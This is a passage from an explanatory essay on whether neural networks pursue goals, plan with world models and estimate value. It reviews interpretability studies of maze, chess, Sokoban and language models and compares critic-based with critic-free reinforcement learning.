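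After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the reconstruction fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a different probe's accuracy in predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The activations at that point seem to carry less information about the scene and more about what to do next.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the evidence is modest. With only four possible moves, even a map with random errors would make some mistakes look correct. Overall, the moves also fitted the real grid (86.9 per cent) better than the decoded one (82.5 per cent).

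Editing the model's activations didn't identify a representation of the goal that the model uses. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer changed none of the model's moves in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer always worked, but doing this where the model reads the grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid.

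### Telling a goal from a set of habits

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants the food, and checks whether it still presses the lever when no food comes out. Pressing less suggests that the rat was pressing to get the food, while pressing as much as before suggests a habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but carry on after extensive training, so an action that starts as the pursuit of a goal can become a habit.

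For the corridor robot, the equivalent test is to tell it that the parcel in cell 5 is now worthless. The original nine-parameter policy would fail, while the version that takes the goal as an input could pass. But a lookup table with a row for the message could also pass, so the test is convincing only if it uses many new situations that the system is unlikely to have stored responses for.

A good test also includes changes that shouldn't affect the network's behaviour. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) checks whether a language model choosing among six actions changes its choice when the deciding fact changes and keeps it when an irrelevant cue changes. GPT-OSS-20B fails to ignore such a cue when it detours to useless keys.

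Language models are harder to test because their training text describes how people with goals behave. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Similarly, a model told that a prize is worthless may stop pursuing it because people in stories do. It would be more informative if the model changed course after its own actions stopped bringing rewards, without any text describing the expected reaction.

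Editing a network's activations can provide stronger evidence about whether it pursues a goal than observing its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The distance to the cheese helped predict which it would do.

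Mini and colleagues found that 11 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place, so most of the effect came from the cheese's position rather than from general disruption.

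They could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. Like the effects of editing the Othello board, this is hard to explain if the network has only a large set of separate habits, but we would expect it if the network computes a target location that other parts of it use to choose moves.

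The edits gave only partial control over the network. It was hard to steer the network to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits. The edited activations represent the cheese's location, so in Dennett's terms, editing them is closer to changing a belief than a desire. The tendency to approach the cheese lies in the weights that turn its location into moves.

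### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test for goal-directedness measures an objective property. In their view, a score shows only how well a researcher's chosen model fits the system.

Their main argument is that goals are ambiguous. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or even just something yellow. A test can compare only the goals the researcher thought of, and there is always a more detailed description that fits the same behaviour. Some situations provide no evidence. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, running towards the hole looks no different from wandering at random.

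Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system helps, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They add that a goal can depend on facts outside the system. For example, an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same.

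The black hole is the weakest of these objections, since researchers can test the mouse somewhere its choices matter. The experiment with 1,000 networks is also limited, because those networks only sorted points into categories and so weren't goal-directed under the working definition. The classifier also had to compare the weights of separately trained networks, whereas Mini and colleagues examined the activations of one network and could check their interpretation by changing its behaviour. The result is still a good reason not to expect a single goal detector to work on every network.

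Ambiguity is the stronger objection, but experiments can reduce it. A researcher who suspects that the mouse wants something yellow can offer it a choice between a yellow ball and white cheese. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal but always leaves more than one, as also happens when people try to work out what someone else wants.

Internal evidence therefore answers part of the objection. Researchers still choose which goals to consider and how precisely to describe them, but the maze network's route after an edit doesn't depend on those choices. The hypothesis that the network merely has a habit of heading up and to the right predicts the wrong route in many of the edited mazes. There is no comparable evidence yet for GPT-OSS-20B, because the decoded maps show what information is present but not whether the model uses it to choose its moves.

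Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that simpler tests miss. But no simulation covers every situation a system will meet, and predicting its behaviour in the rest requires a hypothesis about what it is trying to achieve or which habits it has learned.

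## World models and planning inside and outside the network

The maze network computed where the cheese was and moved towards it. It could have done this by reacting to the cheese one move at a time, or by working out a route first. The two methods often produce the same moves, but working out a route requires some knowledge of what each action will do.

### Reacting and planning

A system that reacts computes its action a directly from its situation s:

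a = π(s)

A system that plans uses a world model M to predict where several sequences of actions would lead, then chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. For a sequence of H actions,

ŝ₀ = s

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(ŝₜ, aₜ)

choose the actions that minimise C(ŝ_H) + G(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_H)

The hats mark predictions. C is the cost of the final situation, G adds a penalty if anything dangerous happens on the way, and H is the planning horizon.

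For the corridor robot, let C be the parcel's final distance from the charger in cells, and let G be 100 if the battery runs out anywhere except at the charger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with six units of battery and plans six moves ahead. Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences, only "right, right, left, left, left, left" brings the parcel to the charger, giving C + G = 0. With five units, the battery runs out on the same sequence when the robot and parcel are in cell 2, so C + G = 1 + 100 = 101. The best sequences now visit the charger and leave the parcel in cell 5, giving C + G = 4.

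A longer horizon gives a better plan. With ten moves there are 1,024 sequences, including one with a cost of 0, which goes two moves left to recharge, four right to the parcel and four left to bring it home. But the number of sequences doubles with every extra move and passes a billion at 30 moves, so practical planners examine only the most promising ones. If the world model is a neural network, they can also start from one sequence and improve it in small steps, much as training improves parameters. Many planners carry out only the first action and then plan again from the new situation, a method called model-predictive control.

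The search gives a first action for every situation s, so the planner's first action is also a function of s, and we could write the whole planning program as a = π(s). This formula describes which action a system takes in each situation, but not whether the system compared predictions to find it.

### The claim that language models only react

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, Yann LeCun described two ways to build an agent. One maps states to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he said that agents based on language models work this way. The other uses a world model to search for actions, as his company, AMI Labs, does.

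LeCun's description of language-model agents is correct in that their programs usually contain no separate world model and no search procedure. The agents might still be able to imagine the effects of their actions, because a trained mapping could contain knowledge of effects, and could even compare possible futures, between its input and its output. A language model can also write out what it expects each option to lead to before it chooses. We therefore need to test whether a network that only outputs actions has to contain a world model, and whether such networks use one to choose.

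### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* proves a theorem that answers the first question. In the theorem, the agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and always chooses the same action for the same input. Its environment has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another never changes.

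A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach cell 5, then reach cell 1", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ (delta), meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem does not depend on how the agent works or was trained.

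The proof extracts the world model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so that a move right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. This example ignores the battery, because a flat battery would be a dead end, which the theorem excludes. The robot has to try the move ten times, returning to cell 3 whenever necessary. It wins if its first move of the run is left and at most k of the ten tries succeed, or if its first move is right and more than k succeed.

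Starting right wins with probability 0.68 when k = 7, and starting left wins with probability 0.62 when k = 8. A robot that always picks the better option therefore switches from right to left between these values, so an observer who sees only its first moves can infer that about eight tries in ten succeed. With a hundred tries, the switch comes between k = 79 and k = 80, which gives a finer estimate. Repeating this for every situation and action recovers the whole world model without inspecting any activations.

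If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the slipping wheels, with P = 0.8, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it sometimes succeeds at very long goals. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 10 per cent could be wrong by almost 0.005, five times the probability, so it might encode nothing about one-in-a-thousand accidents.

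The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent whose goals are always one move away need not encode any transition probabilities, even if it acts perfectly. Suppose a robot in cell 3 has to reach cell 4 on its next move. It should go right whether its wheels grip 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent, because going left never works. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can recover the probability from its behaviour.

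Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The same study tested how much this matters by training agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent had some goals it always failed at, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

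### When the agent can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole situation. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two sides of an either-or goal succeeds half the time whatever k is, and its choices carry no information. The paper also proves that much simpler goals, each a choice between just two sequences, are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

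The result is weaker than it sounds, because it covers even a robot with no sensors. Since the goals have no deadline, such a robot can wander at random until it has tried the move from cell 3 a hundred times. Only its first move matters, and to choose it the robot has to know how often the wheels slip. But the goals refer to the robot's true position, so it could reach one without detecting that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world, and that a time penalty might also make the result false.

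An agent's parameters can't already contain the right model of an unfamiliar environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that receive no description of their environment and have to infer it from their own experience. These agents have to keep their world model in memory.

The theorems don't apply directly to language-model agents, whose environments change and are not finite in practice. An agent that is good at every goal is probably impossible anyway, as *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues from the big world hypothesis. The paper also proves that good performance on a small set of goals guarantees knowledge of only some transitions. By this reasoning, an agent that reliably repairs software has to encode a lot about what commands do to files but could encode very little about what happens to a stack of plates. That would fit LeCun's complaint that AI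 can write code but can't clear a dinner table.

The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. A lookup table with the best action for every history and goal would satisfy them, and an observer could extract accurate probabilities from its rows, even though the table predicts nothing when it runs. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it plans.

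### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero in their paper *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines this network with a search through future positions, but they ran it alone, with one forward pass per move. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token.

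The study tested whether the network represents the third move while choosing the first, counting each player's turn as one move. It used 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move would have little reason to give up the knight.

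The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the computation for the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect on average, measured in log odds.

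One part of layer 12 often passes information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one attention weight that links these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights, could cut the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent or lower. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained network.

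Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so their experiments didn't establish that the network compares alternatives, which the planning formula requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. Both studies chose difficult positions, and the network may rely much more on rules of thumb in ordinary ones.

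Look-ahead can also find the right move without determining the network's choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles, but 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the activations against this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

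The network has a second output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Trying both moves and comparing the ratings, as a search procedure does, would therefore have corrected nearly all these mistakes.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The evidence that networks compare and revise plans is better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the network a world model or a search procedure. The network is recurrent and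 updates its internal state three times before each move.

The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short path that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

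The network's plans improved when it had more time to compute. Making the player stand still for five steps gave the network 15 extra updates, and the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time when it began to represent future moves.

Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The network normally chose the short path. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short path, and its direction for the first step of the long path to the activations at the appropriate square. Edits to the last layer made the network complete the level by the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player and 80.6 per cent for the box. Edits of the same size in directions taken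 from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 per cent of cases for the player and 4.1 per cent for the box.

This is strong evidence that training alone can produce planning in the full sense, because the network forms sequences of future actions, improves them and acts on the result. It also shows that a simple recurrent loop can give a network time to search. But the network's internal state has the same grid layout as the puzzle, which makes planning unusually easy. Bush and colleagues leave open whether general-purpose networks learn to plan in general environments.

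### Choosing the rhyme first

Much of the evidence for planning in language models comes from verse. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, recount an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

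The experimenters checked that the model used these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases, usually in a sentence that suited it. The model may not always work this way, because they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined.

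A model can represent a future word without planning for it. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, its later outputs are predictable, but it doesn't need to plan them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of the later word must cause it to write that word, and must also shape the words that lead up to it. A model that plans should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant".

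Hanna and Ameisen tested open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Where "an" was needed, the largest model usually wrote it, while the smallest always wrote "a". Boosting the features for the planned word corrected many of the mid-sized models' mistakes. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, although their lines rhymed more than half the time. Both forms of planning improved with size, and the Qwen-3 models are much smaller than today's leading ones. *What's the plan?* (2026) used its own measures to compare language models and found planning circuits that parallel those in Claude.

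The poems contradict the claim that a language model's next word can't depend on where its later words should lead. They're weaker evidence that a model can predict physical events, because planning a rhyme only requires it to anticipate its own text. LeCun could accept this evidence and still say that a language model can't foresee what will happen to a plate.

### What explicit search still adds

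Chess is a good test of whether search still helps a trained network, because the same network can play with or without it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, uses a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to estimate who will win. Its search repeatedly follows promising moves from the current position and rates the position it reaches. After hundreds of these simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

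Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared such programs with a 270-million-parameter transformer that doesn't search. They trained it on 10 million human games in which Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. The transformer learned to predict these estimates and plays the move with the highest one. They then tested the programs in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles.

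| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270M transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used to label the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

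Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 98 per cent against the policy network alone for AlphaZero and 96 per cent for Leela. Even the versions that use only the value network do a little planning, because they must apply the rules of chess to each legal move before rating the resulting position. That single step adds 215 points to AlphaZero's rating.

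The transformer is also far better than most human players. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the more cautious "master", partly because the same transformer was rated 2299 in the engine tournament. The transformer plays without search, but its training depended on it. Labelling the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching by Stockfish. The transformer was still 412 points weaker than the Stockfish that labelled the data.

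The training method may explain part of this gap. Leela's network learns to copy how often a search tried each move, which isn't quite the best guide for a player that can't search. It also learns from positions that arise when both sides search, but a weaker player without search gets into different positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* therefore trains the network further on games it plays against itself without searching, and rewards it only for the results.

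Better networks have so far made search stronger instead of replacing it. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new 191-million-parameter network for Leela. Versions of Leela that combined it with search won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. A better network also makes search more efficient. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero defeated the Stockfish of its day while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

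Search works well in chess because the rules are a perfect world model that takes almost no computation to run. A learned model makes mistakes that build up. If each predicted step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are never corrected, a 50-step prediction is completely right only about 60 per cent of the time. Search can also make a model's errors worse, because it tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose the corridor robot's model wrongly predicts that the battery recharges in cell 4. The planner will then underestimate the energy needed for every plan that goes through cell 4, so it will choose one of those plans and the robot may run out of power.

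### Planning with learned world models

For tasks like clearing a table, nobody can write down the rules, so a planner needs a learned model. LeCun argues that such a model shouldn't try to predict every pixel of a video, because most details are unpredictable and irrelevant. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor works out how this list will change:

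z₀ = E(current image)

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(ẑₜ, aₜ), starting from ẑ₀ = z₀

A user can give a robot a task by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner then searches for actions that make the final prediction ẑ_H as close as possible to E(goal image). This is the same calculation as in the corridor example, with the distance between these two lists of numbers as the cost C.

Training has to stop the encoder from giving the same list of numbers for every image, which would make the predictor always right but the model useless. LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, does this with a training term that pushes the lists towards a multidimensional bell curve, spread evenly in all directions. V-JEPA 2, from 2025, first learned from a million hours of video and a million images, without labels, by predicting the encoded content of hidden parts. A later version also takes a robot's actions as input, so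 it can be used for planning.

LeCun presented robot planning with V-JEPA 2 and planning results for LeWorldModel as support for this approach. These results are evidence that a planner can work with a model learned from images, without hand-written physics. They don't by themselves show that a policy would do worse. A fair comparison would give the planner and the policy the same data and computing time, then test them on goals absent from their training, where the planner should have the greatest advantage.

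Bush and colleagues cite results in which policy networks of the type they studied outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a world model and searches with it. The policy networks had learned to search from both ends of the problem at once, which may suit Sokoban better than the search MuZero's designers wrote. So a separate planner guarantees that a system compares predicted futures, but not that it compares them well.

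Long tasks are hard for both. LeCun proposes planning at several levels. Someone in a New York office who wants to get to Paris first decides to go to the airport, then decides to take a taxi, and then decides to walk down to the street, without planning every muscle movement in advance. Models at the higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail, and each level would set subgoals for the one below. He would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result.

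The division between policies and world models is also becoming less clear. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats both as parts of one prediction problem. If h is the history, a the next action and o the observation that follows, then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a)

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model, so one network can learn both. Some recent robot systems, called world-action models, are built this way. Zhu adds that ordinary text contains examples of both kinds. A language model learns to continue "The door was locked, so she" with an action and "She dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it" with a consequence.

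A language model can act as its own world model. It can list some options, write down what each would probably lead to, and choose between them, using only the loop that feeds its output back in as input. A hand-coded planner would be extra architecture, even if the same network supplied every prediction. In both cases, the result depends on how accurate the predictions are and on what counts as a good outcome.

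## How a system evaluates what is at stake

The corridor robot's planner scored each plan by where it ended. A system that has to act before it can predict where a plan will end needs an estimate of how well things are likely to go from its current situation.

### The value of a situation

Reinforcement learning defines this estimate exactly. Suppose a policy starts in situation s and receives the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on after its moves. The value function V(s) is the average, over everything that might happen, of

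r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the corridor robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel in cell 5 and −10 for running out of battery away from the charger. Either event ends the run, and γ is 0.9. From cell 2 with a full battery, going right gets the robot to the parcel on its third move and is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Going left takes it to the charger first and to the parcel on its fifth move, so that is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With one unit of battery, going right is worth −10 because it strands the robot at once, while going left is still worth 0.66 because the charger refills the battery.

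| Situation | Value of going right | Value of going left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, eight units of battery | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Cell 2, one unit of battery | −10 | 0.66 | 10.66 |

The last column shows how much depends on the choice of move. If the robot acts well, its prospects fall only from 0.81 to 0.66 when the battery is low. But a wrong move now reduces them about seventy times as much as before. V(s) alone doesn't show this, so the system also needs the values of individual actions, or a world model that lets it look one move ahead.

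### Learning from changes in the estimate

A robot could learn these values by finishing many runs and averaging the results. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects the estimate after every move. *Start Classifying* gives the standard error term, which for a reward r is

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

V(present situation) ← V(present situation) + αδ

The error δ (delta) is positive if the move turned out better than the old estimate and negative if it turned out worse. The number α sets the size of the correction.

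Every value starts at 0, and α is 1, which works here because nothing in the corridor is random. On each run, the robot starts from cell 2 with a full battery and goes right. On the first run, only the final move produces an error, and V for cell 4 rises to 1. On the second run, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 has an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so V for cell 3 becomes 0.9. On the third, V for cell 2 becomes 0.81. After that, the errors are all zero until something changes. If someone takes the parcel away, the robot gets an error of −1 when it arrives in cell 5.

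With accurate values, planning also takes much less computation. The planner in the previous section compared 64 sequences to look six moves ahead. With a value function, the robot in cell 2 only has to compare 0.9 × V(cell 3) with 0.9 × V(cell 1), using the battery level it would have in each.

### Critics in training

According to *Le Critique* (2026), a critic for a language model is typically a copy of the model with an extra output that gives its estimate of the value as a single number.

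Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why critics are useful in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Without one, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and training then applies that score to every step. A critic lets training discourage a decision as soon as the line of reasoning it led to starts to look unpromising. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

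*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics for language models may distinguish one answer from another but fail to track how the prospects change within a single answer, a problem it calls value flattening. Such a critic can still reduce noise in training, but it can't identify the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### Training without one

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward rᵢ, mainly for whether the final answer is correct. The advantage of answer i is

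Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose correct answers get 1 and wrong ones 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If 12 are correct, the advantages become 0.58 for correct answers and −1.73 for wrong ones, so a rare failure on an easy question has a larger effect than a common success. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in any mistakes a correct answer contains.

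This method still estimates V for the question before the model has written anything, using the group's average reward. It does not estimate V at later points in the answer. Even so, the first version of the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no part of its training scored individual steps.

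DeepSeek said it left out the critic because a second network of about the same size takes a lot of memory and computing time, and because it is hard to predict the final result from a partial answer that the model may later revise. When Patel raised the prediction problem, Sutskever said it showed "such lack of faith in deep learning" and predicted that value functions would come into use. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a carefully tuned version with a critic came close to the version without one, so the comparison doesn't show that critics fail.

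Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs. A critic reduces the noise in each update, but its errors can also turn the update in the wrong direction. Larger batches of attempts average out the noise and leave the wrong turn in place. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect, by

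c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the best alignment the method can reach, ν (nu) measures its noise, and B is the number of attempts in a batch. Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts, the method with the critic scores 0.57 and the other scores 0.30, so the critic helps. Their scores are equal at 1,500 attempts, and with 10,000 the method without a critic scores higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.80.

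The experiments with language models followed the same pattern. In tasks where a model typed commands into a computer, training with a critic on batches of 128 attempts matched training without one on batches of 512, and took about a quarter of the computing time. With batches of 2,048, the methods tied, and the version without a critic took less computing time. When tasks were longer, the critic remained an advantage at larger batch sizes. In a simulated pendulum task, the batch size at which the version without a critic overtook one that relied heavily on its critic rose from 4 when runs lasted five actions to 65,536 when they lasted 200. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or the tests used for grading, which would not normally be available when the system is in use.

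Using a critic in training therefore mainly helps a system learn more from each attempt. Sutskever conceded as much when he said that anything a value function can do, "you can do without, just more slowly". But if a task takes months and allows only a few attempts, a system without a critic could fail to learn it at all.

### Critics that help to choose

A system can also use its critic while it acts, as AlphaZero does when it rates the positions in its search. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a language model proposes several ways to continue its reasoning on a mathematics problem, and a separate value model scores them to guide the search. On four school competitions, this method, with a value model of 1.5 billion parameters, beat both majority voting and picking the best of several complete answers. It also needed less computation to match their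 results.

*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) explains why selecting continuations by their value should help. If a system gives more weight to continuations with higher true values, its expected result is at least as good as it would be if the model chose among the same candidates as it normally does. When the values are estimated, this guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. If a critic overrates confident but nonsensical continuations, the system would select them more often.

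An evaluator used in this way is extra architecture in the running system, but it is still a learned mapping. The chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied produced both the policy and the value estimate.

### Estimates inside the policy

A policy can also contain information about values without a separate output for them. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the value of the action and τ (tau) sets how random the choices are. Then

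ln π(right) − ln π(left) = (Q(right) − Q(left)) / τ

Anyone who knows τ can therefore calculate the difference in value from the policy's probabilities. With τ = 0.1 and the values in the table, the robot in cell 2 goes right 82 per cent of the time when its battery is full and almost never when it has one unit left.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used a relation of this kind to motivate a search for value estimates in language models. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. They then kept only the activations that mattered most to the probe, and found that less than 1 per cent were enough. Given one question that a model later answered correctly and one that it got wrong, this method assigned the higher value to the first in 67 per cent of cases, averaged over four models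 and two tests. Using only the length of the question was right in 62 per cent of cases, so the success was modest.

Removing these activations had more striking effects. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a maths test fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers they tried. Removing random activations left it at 74.6 per cent. Factual recall, which they also tested for one layer, hardly changed. But Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and warn that the selected activations may overlap with unusually large ones, so removing them could have disrupted reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

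They also found activations that tracked the temporal-difference error from one paragraph to the next. They named these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal similar errors in predicting reward. Using them to choose among four candidates for each paragraph gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random. So the models had some information about whether their reasoning was going well, which they didn't fully use when writing normally.

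### Fear of an overdose

The stakes include both the probability of a correct answer and what the person asking could lose. Someone who asks for medical advice may have a great deal to lose, and the model has to judge this from the text.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such judgements in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers compiled 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

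In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they had taken and asked for advice. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number in the message changed, so the network had to combine it with what it had learned about the drug, rather than simply respond to emotional words.

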